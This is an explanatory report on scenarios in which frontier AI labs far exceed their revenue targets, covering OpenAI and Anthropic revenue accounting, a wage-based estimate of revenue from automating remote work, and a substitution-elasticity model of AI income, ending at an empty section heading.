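# Transformative AI scenarios in which frontier labs earn far more than their revenue targets

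## What do the labs expect to earn, and how have their targets fared?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. Outsiders can follow the finances of two of them fairly well: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A third, Google DeepMind, belongs to Alphabet, which reports the lab's income together with that of the rest of Google's business. The labs sell monthly subscriptions to people and firms, and they charge developers and companies according to how much they use the models. Some sales go through cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and offer the labs' models alongside it.

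The business is young and has grown very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from roughly $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). In a funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) said its own had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, and on that basis called itself the fastest-growing technology company in history. The figure was $9 billion at the end of that year, and Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion in May 2026.

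Both labs give investors projections of their future revenue. Here, "revenue target" means any such projection, whether the lab published it or journalists got it from internal documents. The targets for around 2030 are hundreds of billions of dollars a year. These are high targets for such young companies, but in some scenarios the labs would earn far more.

Those futures usually involve transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on the size of the economic effect, not on how the AI works or whether it resembles a human mind.

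AI would most directly raise lab revenue by doing remote cognitive work, which is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, such as programming, bookkeeping or drafting contracts. If AI could do most of this work, the labs would be selling a replacement for paid labour, a far bigger market than software. Anthropic has put its own potential market at $30 trillion.

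### How the labs count revenue

Most confusion about lab revenue comes from mixing up different ways of counting it. Booked revenue is what a company records under accounting rules for services it delivered in a finished period. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year.

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, and adding one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Under this formula, a lab with $100 million of usage fees in four weeks and $50 million of subscription fees in a month would report a run rate of $1.9 billion ($1.3 billion plus $0.6 billion), even if it had been open for only a few months.

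A growing company's run rate is well above its booked revenue. Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would make $67.8 billion, but the company reported a run rate of $81 billion on October 31. Ehsan calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, so roughly $10 billion of the $13 billion gap comes from growth during October. The other $3 billion arises because revenue was higher in September than in the average month of that quarter. Run rate and booked revenue measure different things, and only booked revenue should be compared with a calendar-year target.

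The run rate is also the less reliable of the two. Anthropic cautions that it can fluctuate with holiday usage and can include revenue from customers who the company later finds violated its usage policies. Anthropic also acknowledges that no outsider has verified the internal data behind it.

Labs also differ in how they count sales through cloud partners. When a customer pays a dollar to use a lab's model on a partner's platform, the partner keeps part of it. A lab that reports gross revenue counts the whole dollar and treats the partner's share as a cost, while a lab that reports net revenue counts only what it receives. In Patience's (2026) example in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, OpenAI counts about 20 cents of that dollar and Anthropic counts all of it. Anthropic's later share-sale filing confirmed that it reports gross revenue, as Cape Fear Advisors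 (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read*.

In autumn 2026, this bookkeeping made OpenAI's revenue appear to fall by $20 billion, although the company had not lost any customers. Axios reported on September 29 that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, and the Financial Times reported on October 8 that it was approaching $50 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). The Financial Times attributed the larger figure to some of OpenAI's investors, who had tried to restate its revenue so that they could compare it directly with Anthropic's.

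Other accounts differ on where the $70 billion figure came from. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI, while a source who spoke to CNN denied that it came from the company. The Information, a technology news site, traced it to a single investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September.

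Friar's remark allows a rough check. Growth of 70 percent to $50 billion implies a start near $29 billion, while the same growth to $70 billion implies a start near $41 billion. The second starting figure is close to the "more than $40 billion" that the press had reported for mid-August, which still included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, even though OpenAI stopped receiving that income around April. So the investor may have applied the right growth rate to the wrong starting figure.

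OpenAI's booked revenue also fits the lower figure. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts it at $10 billion for the quarter, or $40 billion annualized. That is about what one would expect if the run rate rose from $29 billion to $50 billion over those three months. By OpenAI's own counting method, $50 billion is the right figure.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is probably real, though smaller than reported. Anthropic booked $17 billion in the quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, but it used a more generous method of counting sales made through partners. If it counted only 20 cents of each dollar of those sales, as OpenAI does, about half of its sales would have to go through partners before the two companies had equal revenue.

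### How the targets have moved

OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 has risen repeatedly. It was about $200 billion in 2025. In February 2026, Ghaffary reported a figure above $280 billion, citing a person familiar with the matter, and by September 2026 the forecast was about $350 billion. EconoTimes (2026) reports a projection of $105 billion by 2027, which it labels unverified.

Anthropic's known targets don't reach as far ahead. In 2025 its goal for all of 2026 was about $26 billion. By June 2026 it was telling investors to expect $10.9 billion in the second quarter and a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described July's run rate of more than $65 billion as a third of what Anthropic projects for 2028, which implies a projection close to $200 billion.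 Anthropic's share-sale filing contains no forecast.

| Lab | What the target covers | Target | Became public | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue in 2030 | $200 billion | 2025 | Open |
| OpenAI | Revenue in 2030 | Over $280 billion | February 2026 | Open |
| OpenAI | Revenue in 2030 | About $350 billion | September 2026 | Open |
| OpenAI | Revenue in 2027 | $105 billion (unverified) | December 2026 | Open |
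| OpenAI | Run rate at the end of 2026 | $70 billion or more | October 2026 | Near $50 billion in November |
| Anthropic | Revenue in 2026 | Near $26 billion | 2025 | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Anthropic | Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | By June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Anthropic | Run rate at the end of July 2026 | Above $50 billion | June 2026 | Above $65 billion in July |
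| Anthropic | Revenue in 2028 | Close to $200 billion (implied) | Before the October 2026 filing | Open |

The table's evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's results come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and from two amendments in November. The 2026 quarters are unaudited, but misstating them would expose the company to lawsuits. OpenAI's results come from people who described to reporters what the company had told investors.

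### Targets beaten and missed

Anthropic had passed its full-year revenue target for 2026 by the end of September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue from the first amendment as $16,286 million in the first half of the year and $16,956 million in the third quarter. These add up to the $33.2 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If sales held at October's pace through December, revenue for the year would be about $53 billion, or twice the target.

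Anthropic's growth slowed over the summer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, after rising about 144 percent the quarter before. Anthropic added $6.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, the first time a quarterly increase was smaller than the one before it. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented extra computing power at short notice and at high prices.

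Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, and mentions claims that usage dips in the third quarter anyway. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth. The October figure, which came out two weeks later, supports that forecast so far. The run rate rose about 14 percent that month, a pace that would compound to 48 percent over a quarter.

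Anthropic warns in the filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. The warning deserves some weight, but not much. Companies selling shares list every risk they can think of, because disclosing a risk makes it harder for investors to sue over it. A slowdown is also easy to predict when quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. Anthropic doesn't say how soon growth will slow or how far it will fall, which investors would want to know.

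OpenAI, by contrast, fell almost 20 percent short of its revenue plan for the third quarter, which implies a plan of a little over $12 billion. Its revenue still rose nearly 50 percent, which The Information describes as a rebound from a slower period. In October, OpenAI told investors that it expected a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, with most of the increase coming from business customers. That required growth of 40 percent in three months. The run rate was still near $50 billion in November, so nearly all of that growth would have to come in December.

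Taken together, the two labs' targets have been poor predictors of revenue in both directions, even a quarter or two ahead. That is some reason to treat a target for 2030 as a loose guide, since actual revenue could be far above or below it.

### What would count as a high-revenue scenario

A high-revenue scenario is one in which the frontier labs earn at least three times the revenue targets they had in autumn 2026. The date is fixed because a lab that kept raising its targets just ahead of its sales would otherwise never qualify. The threshold is $1.05 trillion in 2030 for OpenAI, based on its latest target, and about $600 billion in 2028 for Anthropic, based on its implied target. Anthropic's threshold for 2030 would presumably be higher. With Google DeepMind and the other developers included, combined revenue would be in the trillions.

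The choice of three is somewhat arbitrary, but a much lower multiple would include ordinary events. The switch between ways of counting revenue changed OpenAI's reported run rate by a factor of 1.4, and OpenAI has changed its 2030 target by a factor of 1.75 in about a year. Anthropic is on course to beat its 2026 target by a factor of about two, and nobody takes this as a sign of a new industrial revolution. Revenue of three times targets this large would be hard to explain by accounting or a good year.

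Anthropic's 2026 revenue is weak evidence for that future, because a lab with one very successful line of business would beat a one-year target whether or not AI went on to transform the economy. Anthropic seems to be such a lab. Patience attributes its growth mainly to adoption by large companies and to Claude Code, its programming tool. The forecast that Anthropic exceeded by about $27 billion was also made when the company was earning only a few billion a year. The size of the excess shows that forecasting was difficult in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about whether customers will want to spend a trillion dollars in 2030.

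Anthropic may also have beaten its targets partly by winning customers that OpenAI had counted on. OpenAI missed some of its own targets in the same year, and companies can switch models fairly easily. If Anthropic did gain revenue this way, total spending on AI has exceeded expectations by less than Anthropic's results alone suggest. The high-revenue scenario concerns the labs' combined income, which doesn't rise when customers move from one lab to another.

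OpenAI must grow by roughly 70 percent a year to get from a run rate of $50 billion in November 2026 to revenue of $350 billion in 2030, and by roughly 130 percent a year to reach three times that amount. Anthropic also needs to grow by about 70 percent a year to meet its implied target for 2028. To reach three times that target, it would have to more than triple its revenue every year, because 2028 is so close.

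Both labs grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026. A quarterly rise of 47 percent, sustained for a year, multiplies revenue by more than four and a half, and at that pace Anthropic's run rate would pass $600 billion early in 2028. But the same accounts also show that Anthropic's quarterly growth rate fell by about two-thirds between the second quarter and the third. If it kept falling by two-thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at around $84 billion a year, barely above October's run rate. October's 14 percent rise makes such an abrupt halt look unlikely, but the high-revenue scenario depends on growth lasting for years, which one month of growth cannot establish.

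## How much revenue would automated remote work bring?

The most direct way to size the labs' possible revenue is to start from what employers now pay people for work that AI might take over. Multiplying five numbers gives an estimate:

Revenue = wage bill × remote share × automated share × relative price × capture share

The wage bill is what all workers earn in a year. The remote share is the fraction of the wage bill that pays for remote cognitive work, and the automated share is the fraction of that work that AI does. The relative price is what customers pay for AI work, as a fraction of what they used to pay people for the same work. The capture share is the fraction of spending on AI work that reaches model developers. The rest goes to intermediaries, such as cloud providers and software firms that build products on the models.

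Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year and replaces all of that work with an AI service costing $10,000 a year, a relative price of 20 percent. If the software company selling the service pays half of that revenue to the lab behind the model, the lab receives $5,000, or ten cents for each dollar of wages replaced.

Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the result, but some are much more uncertain than others. The world's wage bill is probably known to within about 10%, while reasonable guesses about the relative price in 2030 differ by a factor of ten.

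### Wages for work that people can do remotely

World output is about $120 trillion a year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). Economists usually put labour's share at slightly more than half, so the global wage bill is roughly $60 trillion. That figure is for today's economy, and AI that did most remote work would probably make the economy larger.

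The best-known estimate of the remote share comes from the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments wanted to know how much work could continue under lockdown. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) sorted every US occupation by whether people can do it entirely at home. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves, based partly on surveys of workers. They classified an occupation as impossible to do entirely at home if, for example, it required working outdoors every day or operating vehicles or machinery.

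Dingel and Neiman then counted how many people worked in each occupation. They found that 37 percent of US jobs could be done entirely at home, and that these jobs accounted for 46 percent of all US wages. On average, these jobs therefore paid about 45 percent more than other jobs. The formula starts from wages, so it uses the 46 percent figure.

The global share is probably lower than the US share. When Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries, they found that a smaller share of jobs could be done remotely in the poorer ones. But rich countries pay a large part of the world's wages, so the gap between the US and the world should be smaller for wages than for jobs. A cautious choice is 34 percent, the researcher Matthew Barnett's estimate of the share of US work tasks that people can do remotely.

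The pandemic measure has problems when applied to automation because Dingel and Neiman asked whether people could do a job from home, not whether software could do it. A therapist can see clients by video, but many clients will still want a human therapist. The two economists also regard their 37 percent estimate as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

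Dingel and Neiman's method also undercounts remote work, because a job with one essential on-site duty counts as zero even if the rest of it is paperwork. *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) avoids this by rating work activities instead of whole jobs. Four of its authors independently judged whether people could do each activity at home, and the team then calculated the share of such activities in each occupation. The paper also cites a survey of US and British workers in which the share of tasks that people could do at home ranged from about 20 to 70 percent across occupations. Much of the work that AI could take over is therefore in jobs that Dingel and Neiman classed as on-site.

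Remote and on-site jobs also depend on each other. In a summary for CEPR, a European network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned against reading their figures as shares of output, both because of this dependence and because people may be more or less productive at home. An architect's drawings, for example, are worth little without builders. If AI made drawings almost free, the number of builders would still limit how many buildings went up, so customers wouldn't pay much for additional drawings.

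Despite these problems, the estimate of the remote share is unlikely to be off by more than a factor of two. For a larger error, the true share would have to be below 17 percent or above 68 percent, and no estimate here is that low or that high.

### How much of that work AI would do

The share of remote work that is automated depends on the date. Some evidence suggests that AI can already do many of the tasks. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and graded the tasks, which took people about seven hours each. On a subset of 220 tasks, the graders judged the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, to be as good as or better than a human professional's 83 percent of the time.

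That doesn't mean AI could take over 83 percent of the work. If about one result in six is worse than a professional's, and the employer can't tell which, somebody has to check them all. Tawil expects human checking to matter most in law, medicine and financial transactions, where mistakes are expensive, and notes that regulations also protect licensed professions.

Researchers disagree mainly about how long such obstacles will last. In Tawil's account, one camp expects AI to complete many work tasks reliably within five to ten years, while another expects unreliable models and slow organisations to delay this for more than a decade. An automated share of 90 percent is a demanding assumption for 2030, because it requires the first camp to be right about what AI can do and employers to have finished adopting it.

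### A worked example

If wages total $60 trillion a year, remote work accounts for 34 percent of them, and AI automates 90 percent of that work, AI would do work that now pays people $18.4 trillion a year. If customers paid 20 percent of the old wage, they would spend $3.7 trillion a year. If model developers received half of that, their revenue would be about $1.8 trillion.

At a relative price of 2 percent, the same work would bring the developers $0.18 trillion, less than Anthropic's target alone. The labs could therefore automate nearly all the world's remote work and still miss their targets. The table shows developers' annual revenue at other prices and capture shares, with the first three numbers unchanged.

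| Relative price | Capture share 25% | Capture share 50% | Capture share 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.09 trillion | $0.18 trillion | $0.28 trillion |
| 6% | $0.28 trillion | $0.55 trillion | $0.83 trillion |
| 20% | $0.92 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 50% | $2.3 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $6.9 trillion |

The labs would just meet their targets at a relative price of about 6 percent. OpenAI's latest target of $350 billion and Anthropic's of close to $200 billion, which Nolan dates to the end of the decade rather than to 2028, add up to about $550 billion. With a capture share of half, developers' revenue is $9.18 trillion times the relative price, so the price needed is $0.55 trillion divided by $9.18 trillion, or 6 percent. Reaching three times the targets would take a relative price of 18 percent.

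The example's price of 20 percent barely produces a high-revenue scenario, and only if OpenAI and Anthropic receive all the money. If a third of it went to Google DeepMind and other developers, the two labs would need a relative price of 9 percent to meet their targets and 27 percent to triple them. Slower adoption would reduce revenue more. If 30 percent of remote work were automated instead of 90 percent, a price of 20 percent would bring in about $0.6 trillion for all developers combined.

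The two labs' latest run rates, which add up to about $131 billion, offer a check on the method. If all of this revenue came from replacing workers at ten cents per dollar of wages, AI would already be doing work for which people earned $1.3 trillion a year, or about 6 percent of the world's remote work. Job losses on that scale would be easy to notice. Much of the revenue probably comes from tools that people use while keeping their jobs, and from work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The formula leaves out both, so it may understate revenue while AI is mainly an assistant.

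### The $30 trillion market

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. This figure is a "total addressable market", the revenue a company would have if it made every sale in its market (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*). Anthropic reportedly calculated it by counting all the work that AI models could complete, so it measures human labour rather than spending on software.

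It is unclear whether the prospectus Anthropic filed in October repeats the figure. This matters because legal risk gives a company more reason to be careful in a prospectus than in a sales pitch.

The $30 trillion represents only the value of the work in the formula. It is half of the world's wage bill, so it must include more work than the $20 trillion of remote work in the example, or value that work more highly. Treating it as revenue also assumes that the relative price and the capture share are both 100 percent, so that employers pay the full old wage and a single company receives all of it. With the example's figures for automation, price and capture, a $30 trillion market would bring all developers together $2.7 trillion, or $270 billion if the relative price were 2 percent.

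There may well be $30 trillion of work that AI could do, but no industry has ever collected anything like that amount for software. Dina compares the figure with the combined revenue of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, which was $2.4 trillion last year. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, told his followers that the $30 trillion claim was absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. His objection is weaker, since Anthropic sells worldwide and the world's wage bill is about twice the claimed market.

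Other companies have made similar claims before selling shares. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, estimated its market at $28.5 trillion. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by valuing all the miles that people travel by private car and public transport. Five years later, Uber's annual revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1 percent of that figure. Uber became a large company, but investors could hardly have used the market estimate to predict how large.

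*Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (Damodaran, 2026) calls such market estimates a "gaming tool" for founders, investors and bankers. Damodaran, who teaches company valuation at New York University, prefers to work backwards from a company's price to the revenue needed to justify it. If investors value Anthropic at $2 trillion, want a return of 10 percent a year and expect it to keep 30 percent of revenue as profit after tax, Anthropic needs revenue of about $1.2 trillion in ten years. If the market takes 15 years to mature, it needs revenue close to $2 trillion.

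Investors who pay that price therefore expect Anthropic's revenue to reach twice its high-revenue threshold, though in the mid-2030s rather than 2028. By October some were discussing a lower valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, which would reduce the ten-year figure to roughly $0.9 trillion to $1 trillion.

Damodaran repeats the calculation for all AI companies together, including those that sell applications. At a combined value of $5 trillion and a profit margin of 20 percent, they would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years. If all of it came from the remote work in the example, customers would have to pay about 27 percent of the old wage on average.

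### What competition would do to the price

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND study (Price and Suresh, 2026), considers the two ends of the range. In one case, monopolists own most AI systems, and most of the wages that AI displaces become business profits. In the other, anyone can use highly capable AI at about the cost of running it, so new firms undercut existing ones with AI-made goods and services, profit margins shrink, and prices fall across the economy.

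Price and Suresh studied how each case would affect US tax receipts, but the difference matters just as much for the labs. If customers under monopoly paid 60 percent of the old wage and half of that reached the developers, the developers' revenue would be $5.5 trillion. If AI sold at cost, their revenue would depend only on the cost of running the models, not on the wages people used to earn for the work.

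Current prices suggest how far apart wages and AI prices already are. Labs charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research profile for investors, lists prices per million tokens for three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 for text it reads and $10 for text it writes, Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50.

Suppose a task takes a professional seven hours at $50 an hour, and an AI model uses two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens to do it. The professional costs $350. The model costs $6, $12 or $30, which gives relative prices of about 2, 3 and 9 percent. The token counts are guesses, and a long task with many failed attempts could easily use ten times as many. Still, prices on both sides of the 6 percent threshold are plausible today, and 20 percent would be expensive for a task like this.

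Prices could fall further if two labs have models that can do the same job. Each can win customers by undercutting the other as long as the price exceeds the cost of running the model. They can ignore what they spent on training when setting prices, because that money is spent whatever they charge. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them after new releases, and that OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively to attract developers.

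Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to this pressure. The Chinese developer Moonshot released one called Kimi K3 in July 2026, and US companies such as Fireworks rent out access to it. These companies all sell the same model, so they compete mostly on price and service. The coding company Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier Kimi. Alex Brunicki, a venture capital investor, told Nolan that specialised models like this could easily reduce Anthropic's market share.

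### What could keep prices up

Customers may pay more for the best model when mistakes are costly. Tawil notes that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour. A law firm that saves $20 on a contract by using a cheaper model loses money if it then spends an extra hour correcting the contract. Damodaran expects the market to split, with falling prices for basic tools and higher prices for products that replace highly paid labour.

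This argument is convincing for some work, but the amount of such work may shrink. A lab can charge extra for a better model only while the difference matters to the customer. Once a cheap model can do a company's bookkeeping reliably, a more intelligent one adds little. To keep prices high, the labs must keep finding valuable work that last year's models couldn't do.

Scarce computing power could keep prices high for routine work too. If there aren't enough chips to do all the work customers want, the price rises until some customers drop out, however many labs are competing. Open-weight models wouldn't get around the shortage, because they need chips as well. The labs might have to pay most of the extra income to their suppliers, but it would still count as revenue. Revenue could therefore be very high even with prices close to cost, provided the cost itself is high.

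Anthropic's accounts show it was charging well above the cost of its computing power in 2026. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Sacra's figures imply that this rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. This spending covers more than serving customers, so the markup on an ordinary sale was probably larger than these figures suggest.

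Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter even though computing power was scarce and it had to rent extra capacity at high prices. A company in that position would normally charge more, so competition seems to have mattered more than scarcity. The cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue that quarter by a little over 3 percent. If the price fell 3.4 percent every quarter, it would take more than 16 years to fall from 20 percent of the wage to 2 percent. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, though, and AI prices could fall much faster if the labs started a price war.

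Lower prices would also lead customers to buy more, which the formula ignores because it holds the amount of work fixed. A company that pays people to review only its largest contracts might have AI review every contract it signs. If cutting the price from 20 percent to 2 percent led customers to buy five times as much work, revenue would fall by half, to about $0.9 trillion, instead of by nine-tenths. If they bought ten times as much, revenue wouldn't fall at all. Nobody knows how much more work customers would buy overall, and this could easily affect the estimate more than any error in the remote share.

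The labs may also choose not to charge the most profitable price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. *The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) works out how a lab with such aims should set its prices. If the lab values public welfare as well as profit, it should charge closer to the cost of serving one more customer. If it mainly wants to avoid disrupting jobs, it should in the short run charge more than the most profitable price.

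The first policy could raise revenue. If a company charges the price that maximises its profit, a slightly lower price would bring in more revenue but less profit, because serving the extra customers would cost more than the revenue gained. Charging extra to protect jobs would reduce both.

### How much would reach the labs?

The capture share is harder to measure than the price, because software companies rarely disclose how much of their income they pay to labs. When a lab sells directly to the user, as Anthropic does with subscriptions to Claude, it receives the whole payment. When a software company sells a product built on the lab's model, the lab receives only the fee for access to the model. For sales through cloud partners, the share also depends on whether the lab reports gross or net revenue.

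A lab can increase its share by selling finished products itself, but it then competes with its own customers. After Anthropic began selling Claude for Legal, Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. This switch made little difference to the labs' combined revenue. Cursor's use of an open-weight model was more damaging, because Cursor can run that model without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Customers like Cursor are the biggest threat to the labs' revenue because they are large enough to build their own alternatives and spend enough on AI to justify the effort.

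The capture share of one half is a guess, as is the relative price, and both probably differ a great deal between kinds of work. Suppose a fifth of the automated work is difficult enough to sell for 40 percent of the old wage, and competition pushes the price of the rest down to 4 percent. The average price is then about 11 percent of the old wage. If developers capture half of that, they earn about $1 trillion, which is nearly twice the two labs' combined targets but well short of three times. More than two-thirds of that revenue comes from the difficult fifth. If cheap models could also do half of the difficult work, revenue would fall to about $0.7 trillion, even though AI would be doing the same amount of work.

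## What would faster economic growth do to AI revenue?

The wage-based formula assumes a fixed wage bill, so it caps the labs' revenue at what employers now pay people for the same work. That is reasonable if AI replaces some workers and the rest of the economy stays the same. But if AI did most remote work, firms and households would have more to spend, and the price of that work would depend on how much of it AI supplied.

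An industry that drives economic growth may not earn more revenue as a result. Matthew Barnett gives two examples in a study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies, but its share of US output fell to 1 or 2 percent after machines took over much of the work, because people eat only so much, however cheap food becomes. Power looms also made cloth far cheaper, yet textiles became a key part of the British economy during the Industrial Revolution.

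### Output from two kinds of work

Whether AI ends up like farming or like textiles depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another in production. If remote work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other work, firms raise their ratio of remote to other work by about 2 percent when the elasticity is 2, but by only about half a percent when it is 0.5.

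Barnett uses a standard formula for output, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is total output, R is remote work and N is all other work. A is the productivity of the whole economy, and α is the weight of remote work. σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ, so an elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1 and an elasticity of 10 makes it 0.9. Setting Y, R and N to 1 today simplifies the arithmetic and makes A equal to 1 as well.

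When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output. At 0.5, even unlimited remote work would raise output by only about half if the amount of other work stayed the same. When the elasticity is above 1, output can keep growing even if only one kind of work does.

Barnett gives remote work a weight of 34 percent, the same figure used in the wage-based formula. Barnett got it by having the AI model GPT-4o label every task in the O*NET database and checking a small sample by hand. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. The 34 percent weight treats all tasks as equally valuable, which probably understates remote work, since jobs that can be done from home pay more than average.

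Barnett then supposes that AI supplies 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work as people do today, and that half of the remote workers it displaces move to other kinds of work. This raises N by about 26 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, which Barnett considers a pessimistic lower bound, output roughly doubles. At 10, it grows more than tenfold. If this happens over a decade, output grows about 7 percent a year in the first case and more than 25 percent in the second. The second rate is close to explosive growth, usually defined as world output growing by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate.

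### What AI would earn

Barnett calculates output but not AI's income, which the same formula can supply. In a competitive market, a unit of work earns its marginal product, the extra output from adding one more unit. For remote work this is α(Y/R)^(1/σ). Multiplying by the amount of remote work gives AI's total income:

AI income = αR(Y/R)^(1/σ)

Suppose N rises to 1.26 and the elasticity is 0.5. If AI does exactly as much remote work as people do now (R = 1), output is 1.16 times today's, and AI's income is 0.34 × 1.16², or about 45 percent of today's output. If AI does a hundred times as much work (R = 100), output rises to 1.89 times today's, but AI's income falls to 0.34 × 100 × (1.89/100)², or only about 1 percent of today's output. At an elasticity of 10, the same increase in work gives AI 96 percent of the income in an economy 31 times today's size. The table gives all results as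 multiples of today's output.

| AI labour compared with today's remote workforce | Output, elasticity 0.5 | AI income, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 10 | AI income, elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.16 | 0.45 | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| 10 times | 1.79 | 0.11 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 times | 1.89 | 0.012 | 31 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.90 | 0.001 | 303 | 302 |

A huge supply of AI labour can therefore make the labs very rich or destroy most of their revenue, depending on the price of that labour. If the supply of remote work grows to a hundred times today's level, a unit of it sells for 89 percent of the old wage at an elasticity of 10, but for 0.04 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, which separates the two outcomes, AI's share of income stays at 34 percent however much work it does.

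At an elasticity of 0.5, AI's income peaks when AI does about two-thirds as much remote work as people do today. The labs would gain as a group by stopping there. But each could win customers by selling a little more, so competition would push them past that point unless they ran out of computing power.

The worst results in the table are unlikely because no lab would sell AI work for less than it costs to run the model. If the old wage was $50 an hour, 0.04 percent of it is 2 cents. The seven-hour task in the earlier example cost $6 with the cheapest Claude model, or about 86 cents an hour. Unless running costs fell much further, the supply of AI work would stop growing long before the price fell to 2 cents an hour.

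Suppose instead that the price settles at 2 percent of the old wage. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 13 times as much remote work as they do now, and AI earns about 9 percent of today's output, or roughly $10 trillion worldwide. But the formula assumes that all income goes to workers and AI, when roughly half actually goes to owners of capital and other property. Halving the figure to correct for this, and halving it again because only half of the spending might reach the developers, leaves them about $2.6 trillion.

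The wage-based formula gave only $0.18 trillion at the same price, mostly because it holds fixed the amount of work customers buy. That assumes an elasticity of zero, which is lower than any estimate in this debate. Even at an elasticity of 0.3, the same steps give developers about $1 trillion. But these figures describe an economy that has fully adjusted to cheap AI, and firms couldn't find uses for 13 times as much office work by 2030.

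Price cuts still reduce the labs' revenue when the elasticity is as low as 0.5. If the price falls from 20 percent of the old wage to 2 percent, customers buy only about 3.6 times as much, so revenue falls by nearly two-thirds.

### What the formula leaves out

Capital is the biggest omission. Barnett's optimistic case has output growing more than tenfold but doesn't mention the factories, power stations and vehicles needed to produce it. If the supply of AI labour rose a hundredfold while the number of machines stayed the same, machines would become the scarce input, and much of the new income would go to their owners. The same applies to land, energy and raw materials. Building more capital would ease the scarcity, but that takes time and money.

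Other omissions make the estimate too low. The formula includes no progress in robotics, so AI never does physical work. It also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Barnett calls this conservative, because larger economies have tended to produce more inventions, which raise output further. AI that speeds up its own development could make this effect much stronger.

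### The argument from bottlenecks

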